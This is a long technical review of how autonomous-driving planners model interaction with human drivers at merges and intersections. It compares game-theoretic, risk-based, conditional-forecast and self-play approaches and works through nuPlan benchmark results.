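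In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 models of this general kind on the same traffic. They filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, from a drone and studied vehicles turning left or right. Once a second, each modelled driver chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or completing the turn, and then a trajectory to carry it out.

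The models belong to three families. In the first, drivers don't reason about what others want and either hope for the best case or prepare for the worst. The second mixes such drivers with level-1 drivers and, when fitted, has about half of the population in each group. In the third, drivers play a Nash equilibrium over manoeuvres but make quantal errors.

The Nash family with errors came closest to the observed manoeuvres, and in most of its versions it also predicted new ones best. It did so only when the simulated drivers considered a range of trajectories for each manoeuvre another driver might make. When they considered a single typical trajectory, the Nash model predicted worse than all 24 others. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that a planner with time to consider only one trajectory per manoeuvre would do better with a simpler model of the other drivers.

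The situation mattered more than the choice of model. All the models did much better for cars in the middle of a right turn and when the light was red or amber than in other situations. For drivers who accelerated or braked hard, the best model on average was one in which drivers assume the best case and ignore the others' aims. Under any theory of negotiation, it is easy to predict that a driver will wait at a red light, so a signalled intersection is a fairly easy test for these models. Sarkar and Czarnecki also set the weights in the drivers' utility function by hand, and different weights might have changed the ranking.

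Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the timing of drivers' reactions. Besides the simultaneous and turn-taking responses described earlier, they found interactions in which the same driver leads throughout. Simultaneous, turn-taking and leader–follower games each describe some encounters, so a planner that uses only one of them will sometimes model an encounter incorrectly.

### One second at an unsignalled intersection

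Chen and colleagues tested their combination of a neural network and a potential game on intersections without traffic lights, which are rare in the other studies. In 4,707 scenes from two such intersections, the program had to predict each vehicle's motion over the next second from the second before.

When it was also given each vehicle's position at the end of that second, its average error was 0.26 metres at both intersections. Without those positions, the error was about 0.8 metres. GameFormer, a neural network trained with level-k reasoning, did about equally well in both tests.

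One second is too short for much negotiation. The test also doesn't compare the program with a forecast that every car keeps its present velocity. The average acceleration at one of the intersections was 1.3 metres per second squared. A car accelerating at that rate ends up about 0.6 metres from where it would have been at constant velocity, and the average difference over the second is about a quarter of a metre. By this rough calculation, the constant-velocity forecast could have matched the program even when the program was given the end point. Chen and colleagues did include a rule-based model, but its average error at that intersection was 4.6 metres, while a typical car travelled only about 4 metres in the time. The rule was badly matched to the task, so beating it is little evidence that the program predicts well.

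The study also provides little evidence about what drivers care about. The four weights shared by all drivers, on reaching the goal, smoothness, progress and safety, started at 1 and ended between 0.99 and 1.01. Chen and colleagues attribute this to having already scaled the four terms to be comparable. Another explanation is that the neural network accounted for most of the fit, so training barely changed the weights.

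### Two people at a simulated merge

Recorded traffic has a basic weakness as evidence about drivers' decisions. Researchers don't control where the cars start, and they have to infer how drivers used the pedals from the positions that cameras record.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, avoided both problems. They had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two roads became one. Each person saw both cars from above and controlled one of them with an accelerator and a brake pedal, without steering. The two drivers couldn't see or hear each other. Neither had right of way, and both were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The cars started at about 10 metres per second, always on a collision course. Each pair drove 110 merges, with different starting positions and speeds.

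The starting conditions largely determined who went first. In ten conditions, the two cars started differently, and in five of those the same car went first every time, whichever pair was driving. Each metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. By the fitted equation, a car on course to arrive 2 metres ahead at equal speed, like A in the two-car merge, would go first about nine times in ten.

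This fits the game quite well, since "A first" is the better of the two equilibria for both drivers and people mostly choose it. Their first moves were also usually compatible, with one accelerating as the other braked, so they seem to have formed the same expectation before they could act. Drivers had the most difficulty in the symmetric condition, where neither equilibrium has an advantage. They took longest to get off the collision course and collided in 5 of 90 merges, more than in any other condition.

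The two-car game does not explain why the slower car usually went first when both cars would reach the merge point at the same time. The slower car was physically ahead on the approach, since the faster one had to start further back to arrive simultaneously, but costs in the game depend only on the projected lead. A modeller could add a cost for cutting in front of a car that is visibly ahead, but only if they already knew about the effect.

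Siebinga and colleagues' main objection is that people used the pedals in steps. The drivers chose an acceleration, kept it constant for a while, then changed abruptly to another. Plotted against time, their speeds form triangles rather than the curves that a driver continuously minimising a squared speed error would produce. The researchers think people look for a plan that is good enough, keep to it until it no longer is, and then choose a new one. They call this "satisficing" and advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers, though they still consider it valuable for cars that coordinate by radio.

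This is a strong objection to the continuous optimisation in most differential games, but a weaker one to equilibrium itself. A game in which each driver picks one constant acceleration, like the two-car merge, produces this kind of motion, and an optimiser that penalises every pedal movement might too. The set-up may also have encouraged steady inputs, because the steering wheel vibrated whenever a driver deviated noticeably from the initial speed.

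On the Washington recordings, SUMO's error in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was nearly eight times the game's. This does not necessarily mean that real drivers change acceleration smoothly. SUMO changes it in steps, and a model with steps scores badly whenever it mistimes them, even if real drivers also change acceleration in steps.

The experiment also casts doubt on some explanations based on personality. Researchers studying recorded merges have called drivers "courteous" if they let someone in and "rude" if they didn't. Siebinga and colleagues point out that the cars' starting positions could explain much of this difference. In their data, differences between pairs of drivers affected who went first only when the start was fairly even. An estimate of how considerate a driver is, like the social value orientation described earlier, is therefore most useful for even starts,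 because a driver who is clearly ahead would probably go first anyway.

The participants were 18 volunteers with an average age of 25. Each met the same partner 110 times, so they could learn each other's habits. The view from above also makes speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat.

### A model without equilibrium

In a second paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink replaced the game with a model based on risk. Each simulated driver has a plan for the next few seconds and a belief about where the other car will be, based only on how that car is moving. The driver's perceived risk is the probability that the two positions will overlap. If this risk rises above a personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If it stays low for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

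The drivers in this model don't know each other's costs and don't assume that the other is rational. They communicate only through motion, since a change in one driver's speed alters the other's belief. The planning step still optimises comfort and speed, but only occasionally and for one driver at a time.

Siebinga and colleagues used the model to simulate all 990 merges from the experiment. The simulated drivers collided 29 times and the real ones 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 in the experiment, and the simulated speeds followed the same triangular pattern. The model also reproduces pairs in which one person does most of the adjusting, because a driver with a low risk threshold acts before one with a high threshold has a reason to.

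The model is much less accurate about individual encounters. The gaps it produced correlated only weakly with the real ones, and its simulated drivers occasionally stopped completely, which the people never did. Siebinga and colleagues chose ten parameters by hand, some to fit the data, and fitted the thresholds to the same merges they used to evaluate the model. They didn't fit a game to those merges. So people's behaviour at this merge can be explained without an equilibrium, but nobody has shown that the model would predict new drivers better than a game.

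People who would have arrived within half a second of each other collided in 3% of merges, whereas the fitted Washington game produced crashes in 43% of conflicts, even though most of those were less tight. The tasks differ, and the people had the advantage of seeing both cars from above. Even so, people seem to handle close conflicts in a way that the fitted game could not until its designers strengthened the penalties.

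### The same path for different reasons

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a model works. A traffic engineer predicting the queue length at a new junction needs realistic trajectories, and several of these models can provide them.

A planner also has to predict what the other driver would do if the car went first and what the same driver would do if it waited, although only one of these will happen. Rahmani and colleagues call this "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation have neglected. A model can reproduce every recorded trajectory and still get these predictions wrong. The three versions of the Washington model fitted the recordings about equally well, yet they imply quite different reactions to a car that pushes in.

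The game and the risk model also make different predictions that could be tested. In a game, a driver's plan depends on what the other driver wants, so if A learns that B is in a great hurry, A should leave more room before B has done anything. In the risk model, B's hurry makes no difference to A until it shows in B's speed. An experiment could tell only some participants in a coupled simulator about their partner's bonus for arriving early, then compare the two groups' first moves.

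Research on encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, cited by Siebinga and colleagues, suggests that motives do matter. Optimising a short-term payoff could not explain what people do on real roads, so the modellers also needed implicit communication and a "theory of mind", meaning that each person has some idea of what the other is trying to achieve. This supports the criticism of simple payoff games, but it also counts against the risk model, in which drivers consider only where the other car is going.

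The difference also affects how an autonomous car should interpret a lack of response. Suppose the car speeds up slightly at a merge and the motorway driver does nothing for a second. If drivers adjust continuously, as in a differential game, this is a fairly clear sign that the driver doesn't intend to yield. If drivers keep to a plan until something makes it unacceptable, the driver may be willing to yield but not yet have reconsidered. A planner that assumes continuous adjustment will classify the driver as aggressive too early, and may give up a gap that was about to open.

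## How do planners built on prediction or learning handle interaction?

A planner needs to know when other drivers will make room, but not necessarily why. A neural network can learn this from recordings without assuming that drivers minimise a cost, know each other's priorities or expect the same equilibrium. If drivers hold a pedal steady and then change it abruptly, the recordings include that pattern. The network can also forecast every vehicle in the scene at once, whereas most game-based planners handle five players or fewer. But recordings show how drivers responded to other people, and a planner needs to know how they would respond to each action it might take.

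### One merge, three forecasts

Imagine 100 recorded merges in which a ramp car and a motorway car start out level. The numbers are invented:

| | Motorway driver yields | Motorway driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp driver goes** | 55 | 2 |
| **Ramp driver drops back** | 3 | 40 |

A marginal forecast predicts each vehicle's behaviour separately, averaging over what the others might do. Here it gives a 58% chance that the motorway driver yields and a 57% chance that the ramp driver goes. It omits how each driver's choice depends on the other's. A program that treated the two choices as independent would predict that both drivers press on in 24% of merges, but this happened in only 2%.

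A joint forecast assigns a probability to each combination of the two cars' actions, including a 2% chance that both press on. But it treats the ramp car as one more vehicle to forecast. A planner that controls the ramp car chooses that car's action, so it must predict what will follow from each option.

A conditional forecast predicts how the motorway driver will respond to each choice the ramp car could make. The motorway driver yields in 55 of 57 cases (96%) if the ramp car goes, and in 3 of 43 (7%) if it drops back. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo built a network to make this kind of forecast. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), they phrase the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

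*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), another Waymo paper, describes one network that can produce all three kinds of forecast. The model divides each car's path into half-second movements and picks each movement from a vocabulary of 169, much as a language model picks the next word. Sampling the cars together gives a joint forecast, and looking at only one car in those samples gives a marginal one. For a conditional forecast, the program fixes one car's movements in advance and samples the other cars' movements.

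### Accelerating does not open the gap

The 96% in the example may be badly wrong for a planner, because two different stories fit the same table.

In one, motorway drivers wait to see what the ramp driver does and then respond. A planner that accelerates can then expect the motorway driver to yield 96% of the time. In the other, motorway drivers decide first, perhaps because of a slow lorry ahead, and ramp drivers go if they see a gap opening. Seeing a ramp car accelerate is then good evidence that the gap was already there, but choosing to accelerate does nothing to create one. If the planner goes regardless of what the motorway driver is doing, the driver still yields only 58% of the time:

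$$P(\text{yields} \mid \text{ramp car goes}) = 0.96, \qquad P(\text{yields} \mid do(\text{ramp car goes})) = 0.58.$$

The "do" marks an action that the planner imposes rather than observes. In the second story, the chance that both cars press on is 42%, but the conditional forecast is only 4%. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) warn in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that conditional forecasts can be overconfident about a car's influence in this way, and argue that a forecaster should treat the car's plan as an intervention.

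Predicting events in time order removes part of the error. If a model uses the ramp car's whole future path at once, its prediction of what the motorway driver does in the first second can depend on the ramp car's acceleration in the third. MotionLM prevents this by making each predicted movement depend only on the cars' earlier movements. Its half-second steps roughly match human reaction times. Seff and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take at least that long to come off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

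Correct timing isn't enough to identify the cause if the recording leaves out something that both drivers saw. Suppose the motorway driver flashes the headlights, the ramp driver accelerates, and the motorway driver then slows down. A recording of positions alone shows an acceleration followed by yielding, as if the first had caused the second. Seff and colleagues therefore don't claim that their model captures cause and effect. To test whether the acceleration caused the yielding, researchers would need merges in which the ramp driver's decision to go did not depend on what the driver could see, for instance because an experimenter chose the moment.

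A game calculates the motorway driver's response from a cost function, so it doesn't have this problem in the same form. But modellers usually fit that cost function to the same kind of recordings. The Washington data, for example, were compatible with very different weights on avoiding conflicts, and so with very different responses to a car that pushes in.

Conditional forecasts also create a circular problem, because the car needs a forecast to choose a plan and a plan to make the forecast. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* handles this by trying many plans. For each one, it runs SMART, a forecaster that works step by step like MotionLM, to simulate how the other vehicles respond. *INTERACT* (2026) also uses SMART, and makes its forecasts depend on the car's plan without retraining the model. This preserves SMART's original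 accuracy on ordinary forecasts, which custom-built conditional models often fail to match.

### Who adapts to whom

Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*, sort planners by which side adapts. Applied to the merge, their four classes look like this:

| Class | What the planner assumes | What the ramp car does | Main weakness |
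|---|---|---|---|
| Human leader | The motorway driver's motion doesn't depend on the car's plan | Waits unless the forecast already contains a gap | Too cautious |
| Robot leader | The driver will respond predictably to whichever plan the car picks | Goes, expecting the driver to brake | Too confident |
| Joint | One calculation can choose everyone's motion | Goes if that is best overall | The driver hasn't agreed to the plan |
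| Co-leader | Each side responds to the other, and the driver may respond in several ways | Edges over, ready to continue or drop back | Many possible futures to calculate |

Predict-then-plan, also called human leader, is the most common design. Sadigh and colleagues' planner uses the robot-leader design, and Bansal and colleagues' team planner belongs to the joint class.

A Nash planner is harder to classify. Hagedorn and colleagues object that joint planners assume all drivers share the same objective. In a Nash equilibrium each driver has a separate objective, so this objection doesn't apply. But a car that computes one equilibrium and follows its part still depends on the other drivers following theirs, which is the joint planner's main weakness. A game planner comes closer to co-leading if it also allows for other equilibria or for drivers with different priorities.

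Co-leader planners often represent possible futures as a tree, which branches wherever the car could act differently or others could respond differently. The tree grows quickly. DTPP, one of the planners Hagedorn and colleagues review, predicts five states in the first stage and six more from each of those in the second, which makes 30 endings. A third stage with six branches from each ending would make 180, so DTPP stops after two stages.

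### Scoring a list of plans

A simpler planner lists possible motions, simulates each one against a traffic forecast, and carries out the one that scores best. PDM-Closed is a well-known rule-based planner of this type. It can't change lanes, so *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version called SPDM.

SPDM picks target positions in the car's own lane and adjacent lanes, draws a smooth curve to each, and tries several target speeds along every curve. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule, sets the acceleration so that the car approaches the target speed while keeping a safe gap to the vehicle in front. SPDM assumes that all other vehicles keep their current velocity, and scores each motion on collisions, progress and comfort.

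In the two-car merge, such a planner might consider accelerations of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared for car A. If B holds its speed, their scores are 6.4, 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4, where lower is better, so the planner chooses 0.8. The best acceleration without the restriction to these four values would be 0.86. The calculation takes a predictable amount of time because it doesn't have to run until a solution converges. The list can also include dropping in behind B, an option that a solver may miss if it improves a single plan in small steps.

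However, like any planner that uses fixed forecasts, it can freeze if A needs B's cooperation to merge. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, rule-based planners of this kind are nearly perfect in routine driving but struggle with lane changes and merges in dense traffic.

Their own planner, BIBeR, adds a game to the list. A marginal forecaster supplies several possible motions for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. The vehicles then take turns, as in iterative best response, but instead of computing a new motion each one changes the weights $w$ on its existing list:

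$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{cR}.$$

$R$ measures how well a motion would turn out for that vehicle, given the current weights on everyone else's motions. The confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the planner relies on the game rather than the original forecast.

Suppose the forecaster gives the motorway driver a 60% chance of holding speed and a 40% chance of easing off, and holding speed scores 2 points worse because the ramp car is moving over. With full confidence ($c = 1$), one update raises the chance of easing off to 83%. With $c = 0.2$, it rises only to 50%. BIBeR raises $c$ if the game fits the driver's motion better than the original forecast does, and lowers it if the forecast fits better. If a driver doesn't respond to others, BIBeR therefore moves back towards predicting first and planning second.

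This combines the two approaches sensibly. The recordings determine which motions are plausible, and the game determines how the drivers' choices affect each other. But the game can only reweight the motions the forecaster supplies, so it can't add easing off if that isn't on the motorway driver's list.

### Level-k reasoning inside a network

*GameFormer* builds the interaction into the forecaster. Huang, Liu and Lv object that in conditional forecasts, other road users respond to the car's plan but the plan doesn't respond to them. Their network forecasts in rounds named after the levels in level-k reasoning.

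In the level-0 round, the network uses the map and everyone's recent motion to predict several possible paths for each vehicle, including the autonomous car. In the level-1 round, it revises each vehicle's paths in response to the others' level-0 paths. Each further round revises them again using the previous round's results, and the last round produces the car's plan and the forecasts for everyone else together.

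Training penalises the network for departing from what the recorded driver did. From level 1 upwards, it also penalises the network for coming close to any path that the previous round predicted another vehicle might take. When two vehicles are $d$ metres apart and closer than a safety margin, this second penalty is $1/(d+1)$, which gives 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.2 at 4 metres.

In a level-k game, drivers at successive levels can behave in opposite ways, as they do in the two-car merge. GameFormer's levels have little room to diverge like that, because the main penalty pulls them all towards the same recorded path. Even its level-0 round uses the other vehicles' past motion and learns from drivers who were responding to one another. The rounds are therefore better understood as successive corrections to a forecast than as drivers who think different numbers of steps ahead. Accurate predictions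 from the network would be only weak evidence that people reason in levels.

Hagedorn and colleagues classify GameFormer as a joint method. Its plan for the car is consistent with its forecasts for other road users, but they are not guaranteed to behave as forecast.

### Learning against copies of the same driver

Self-play trains a driving policy in simulation, without recordings or an equilibrium solver. The policy is a network that turns what a car observes into its next action, and many copies of it drive on the same simulated roads. Each copy gets a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. Because the other cars run the same policy, they also drive better as it improves.

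Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy through self-play at Apple, using a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network of six million parameters.

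The simulator gave each copy different weights on avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and so on, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. Each copy had access to its own weights but not to the others' weights or destinations. It could observe only their sizes, positions, directions and speeds. To do well, the policy had to respond to signs of aggression or patience in how the others moved. Game-based planners usually handle this with a separate inference step.

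The simulated cars learned to take turns merging, though nobody had programmed them to, and to get through crowded roundabouts and intersections without traffic lights. These skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After about 3 million kilometres, cars in the leftmost lane still couldn't merge reliably, but after 90 million they all could. In another test, the trained policy turned left across an oncoming car if that car gave way, and waited if it didn't.

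Self-play does most of its computation during training. On the road, a car with a trained policy runs a small network once at each step instead of solving a game. The policy also has no fixed planning horizon, because training rewards long-term results. In one case, the policy took a different route to avoid an obstruction 156 metres away.

The simulated cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents when the weights made every driver put safety first. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the simulated cars were all driven by careful copies of one driver, and interacting with the public is much harder. The policy also outperformed the previous best planners on three benchmarks with other kinds of simulated traffic, which is better evidence. All the tests were in simulation, and the policy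 received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them with cameras.

Later projects have relaxed some of these simplifications. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations as its cars, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains one policy by self-play and uses it to teach a second one that drives from images. The benefit of self-play is less certain. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one policy with up to ten copies of itself in traffic and another as the only learner among recorded and rule-based cars, and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

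### Why self-play need not produce human conventions

If training reaches a point where no copy of the policy could get more reward by changing only its own behaviour, the policy is in equilibrium with itself. The policy chooses each action from what it currently observes, so this resembles the feedback equilibria that are hard to compute directly. But a large network is not guaranteed to reach this point. Training improves it through small adjustments, so one would expect an approximate, local equilibrium at best.

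Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why self-play is enough for Go but not for driving. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but a driving policy that has learned one equilibrium can do badly among people who follow another.

Ten players learned through self-play to reach their goals on a simple grid of roads. They learned to drive on one side of the road in some runs and on the other side in others. Both conventions worked well until players from different runs had to share the road. When a player's self-play training also included a few observed actions from the group it would join, it usually learned that group's convention. Imitating those few actions without self-play did not reliably teach it the convention.

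Self-play can also produce a policy that avoids collisions without following right of way. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers set up 63 encounters at intersections and roundabouts, each between a car on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars would have collided at constant speed, but the policy avoided every collision. In 59% of the encounters, however, the car on the main road yielded. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

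So the copies had learned to settle who went first, but not by the rule people use. This isn't surprising, because the rewards included no penalty for ignoring a yield line. A human driver on the side road would normally wait for the car on the main road. If the policy were driving the main-road car and slowed down to yield, both would lose time. If it were on the side road, it might pull out in front of someone who expected it to wait.

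Sisask and colleagues also found that their policy relied too much on other vehicles' cooperation. In a different simulator, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one. Both vehicles braked in time, but neither then resolved the deadlock. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, so some of these faults may disappear at a larger scale. More training may not fix the choice of convention, because it can make a policy better at following a convention that differs from the human one.

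A little human data can help self-play produce a policy that suits human traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for actions to which the first gave a low probability. When tested among recorded vehicles, the new policy had at-fault collisions on 0.7% of trips, compared with 2.1% for an ordinary self-play policy. The rate was 1.6% for SMART, which was trained by imitation on 52 days of driving.

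The new policy also kept larger distances, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. It took an average of 64 time steps to finish a trip, compared with 38 for ordinary self-play. This fits Siebinga and colleagues' finding that people look for a plan that is good enough, since a policy that gets more reward for arriving sooner will hurry in situations where most people wouldn't.

These results are good evidence that human data makes self-play less pushy, but weaker evidence that the policy can negotiate. The recorded vehicles can't react to it, so the test rewards keeping out of the way of cars that never yield. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained only against recordings did even better on this test, with at-fault rates of 0.2–0.3%, but worse when driving among copies of themselves.

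*SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a much larger model of human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on its map, without any recordings from there. The policy can learn the shape of the local roundabouts from the map, but not how small a gap local drivers will accept or how readily they let others in.

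### What operators disclose

Robotaxi companies' research papers don't reliably show what software their cars run. Waymo's papers on conditional forecasts and MotionLM show that its researchers have studied how other drivers respond to a car's plan, and know that a forecast can mistake correlation for causation. But both papers predate 2025 and test forecasting models, so they don't establish how Waymo's cars now choose when to merge.

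Zoox's recall after the Las Vegas crash provides a little more evidence about deployed software. The recalled software relied on a single confident prediction, which is typical of a human-leader planner. But the recall describes a defect in one situation, and the same software may treat other encounters differently.

The truck developer PlusAI says it trains by self-play. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes driving as "a rolling negotiation" and gives the example of a driver on a ramp who hesitates and then darts out. Training by self-play doesn't determine whether the learned policy controls the truck directly or only proposes motions for another program to check.

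An outsider can't place any of these vehicles in Hagedorn and colleagues' classification just by watching it drive. They would need to know whether its forecasts change with each plan it considers, and whether it prepares for more than one response. A car that edges into a gap could be a robot leader that predicts the other driver will brake, a co-leader that also has a plan for dropping back, or a self-play policy that has learned that edging forward usually works.

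## Does planning by equilibrium drive better than predicting first?

To find out which approach drives better, researchers have to put different planners through the same scenes and compare the results. The two-car merge shows how easily such a test can favour one side. Suppose driver A either plans by equilibrium and accelerates at 0.46 metres per second squared, or forecasts that B will hold its speed and accelerates at 0.86. A's cost depends on what B actually does:

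| | B brakes as the equilibrium predicts | B holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A plans by equilibrium** | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| **A forecasts that B holds speed** | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Planning by equilibrium does much better than predicting first when the other cars in the test play the same game as A, but worse when they replay recorded driving. Without replanning, A would have to be about 70% sure that B would cooperate before planning by equilibrium became the better choice.

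### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the other cars should react to the tested car as real drivers do, without running its planner or sharing its cost functions. The planners being compared should choose from the same possible motions and score them with the same costs. Otherwise, one planner may perform better only because it can change lanes or because its designers gave more weight to progress. The predict-then-plan system also needs a strong forecaster. If a game planner beats a system that assumes other cars keep a constant velocity, the equilibrium may have helped, but a better forecast might have done just as well.

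### The frozen merges

The most striking result in favour of game-based planning comes from the ALGAMES solver. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a ramp car and three cars on a crowded motorway from 100 starting states, shifting each car by up to 2.5 metres along the road and turning it by up to 3 degrees. The ramp car should have been able to enter second or third in line. With ALGAMES, it did so in 96% of the runs. With a baseline planner that forecast straight paths at constant velocity, it froze in 85%.

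A frozen car in this test had to slow down and wait for all three others to pass. Each run lasted six seconds and there was no traffic behind the third car, so the result doesn't show how long the wait would be on a busy motorway.

The comparison also changed the other drivers. In the baseline runs, every car used the constant-velocity planner, so the motorway cars had little reason to open a gap until the ramp car was already heading into their lane. Le Cleac'h and colleagues don't say explicitly what controlled the motorway cars in the ALGAMES runs, but their set-up implies that one joint solution controlled all four cars. If so, the motorway cars made room because the same calculation steered both them and the ramp car.

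This is good evidence that cars that all follow one equilibrium can merge where cars that all extrapolate each other's motion get stuck. It provides very little evidence about how a single game-playing car would do among human drivers, and the constant-velocity forecast is a weak baseline. The six-car merge of Käfer and colleagues has the same limitation, since every car is a player in the game, and they tested no other planner.

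### How nuPlan scores a drive

Many recent comparisons use nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scene starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds, and the planner being tested drives one car. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if everyone kept the same speed and direction. A planner that causes a collision or leaves the road scores zero for that scene.

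The benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), describes two kinds of traffic. Log-replay vehicles repeat the recording whatever the tested car does. Reactive vehicles follow the centre of their lane using the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following rule that also sets speeds in SPDM. Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both cases.

Researchers run their planners on several sets of scenes:

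- Val14 has about 1,100 scenes, most of them routine.
- Test14-random is a smaller random selection.
- Test14-hard has the 20 scenes of each type on which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed did worst. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the selection leaves out difficult scenes that it happens to handle well.
- interPlan has 80 scenes that its designers altered by hand to add parked cars, jaywalkers and dense traffic. A separate lane-change set has 30 scenes, ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic.

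Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. For example, *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a version of interPlan with 335 scenes.

### Adding a game to a list of plans

BIBeR, the Bayesian best-response planner of Distelzweig and colleagues, comes closest to a fair test. It starts with 128 possible four-second motions for its own car, taken from SPDM, and five for each nearby vehicle, taken from a forecaster called LAformer. In each of ten rounds, the planner multiplies the weight on each of its own car's motions by $e^{cR}$, as described earlier, and then does the same for the other vehicles.

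For the planner's own car, the reward $R$ combines progress, comfort and a penalty of 1.5 for colliding with another vehicle or coming too close. For everyone else, it contains only the penalty, so the other drivers in this game lose nothing by slowing down. If a motorway driver has a 40% chance of easing off, as in the earlier example, and holding speed incurs the full penalty, that chance rises to 75% after one round at full confidence and 93% after two. (In the real program, the penalty also changes as the car's own weights do.)

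*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* warns that planners which condition their forecasts on the car's own plan can become too aggressive, because they implicitly expect others to yield. BIBeR's rewards create a similar expectation, and its confidence term has to keep that in check. After each observation, the planner updates $c$ for each driver by Bayes' rule:

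$$c \leftarrow \frac{c\,p_{\text{game}}}{c\,p_{\text{game}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{forecast}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{game}}$ and $p_{\text{forecast}}$ measure how well the game's prediction and LAformer's original forecast fit the driver's observed position. Suppose $c$ is 0.5, the typical error is 0.2 metres, and the driver is observed 0.1 metres from the game's prediction and 0.3 metres from the forecast. Then $c$ rises to 0.73. If the distances were swapped, it would fall to 0.27. In tests, adding this term improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

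SPDM on its own, with constant-velocity forecasts and no game, provides the comparison. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a version called BIBeR-CV, which uses constant-velocity forecasts to filter the list before the game starts. They ran all three planners in nuPlan's rule-based traffic and in learned traffic, where SMART, the forecaster described earlier, moves the other vehicles:

| Traffic | Scenes | SPDM | BIBeR | BIBeR-CV |
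|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Val14 | 92.72 | 89.79 | 92.75 |
| Rule-based | Test14-random | 92.54 | 90.92 | 93.01 |
| Rule-based | Test14-hard | 80.75 | 79.57 | 83.00 |
| Rule-based | Lane changes | 84.07 | 81.17 | 84.53 |
| Learned | Val14 | 88.53 | 87.36 | 89.57 |
| Learned | Test14-random | 89.50 | 86.50 | 90.22 |
| Learned | Test14-hard | 75.01 | 75.72 | 76.25 |
| Learned | Lane changes | 63.40 | 70.03 | 66.04 |

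BIBeR's lead of 6.63 points in lane changes with learned traffic is the best evidence for game planning in these tests. The traffic reacts but doesn't use BIBeR's game model, and both planners get their motions from the same generator. But the lead is an average over only 30 scenes, and two scenes going from 0 to 100 points would produce a lead of about the same size.

BIBeR, the game-based planner, kept better safety margins than SPDM but made slightly less progress, although faster progress is the usual argument for using a game. It kept an adequate time to collision in 26 scenes, compared with 20 for SPDM, and its progress score was 50.3, compared with 52.0. It also drove less comfortably, failing the comfort test in eight scenes, while SPDM failed it in two.

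BIBeR scored lower than SPDM in six of the eight rows, partly because vehicles in rule-based traffic move much as a constant-velocity forecast predicts over the next tenth of a second, whereas LAformer learned from human drivers. BIBeR-CV beat SPDM in every row, by at most 2.64 points. Adding a game to a simple safety check therefore seems to give a small but fairly consistent improvement.

### Was it the game or the forecaster?

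BIBeR differs from SPDM in its forecaster as well as its game, and the two planners' scoring functions are similar but not identical. A cleaner comparison would use a planner with SPDM's motions, BIBeR's rewards and LAformer's forecasts, but no game.

With only one round, BIBeR is almost a planner that predicts first, because the car updates before other road users and so responds to LAformer's original forecasts. On Test14-random with rule-based traffic, BIBeR scored 89.89 with one round, 90.43 with two and 90.92 with ten. By this measure, the game added about one point. The test scenes are mostly routine, where a game helps least, so the gain could be larger in lane changes.

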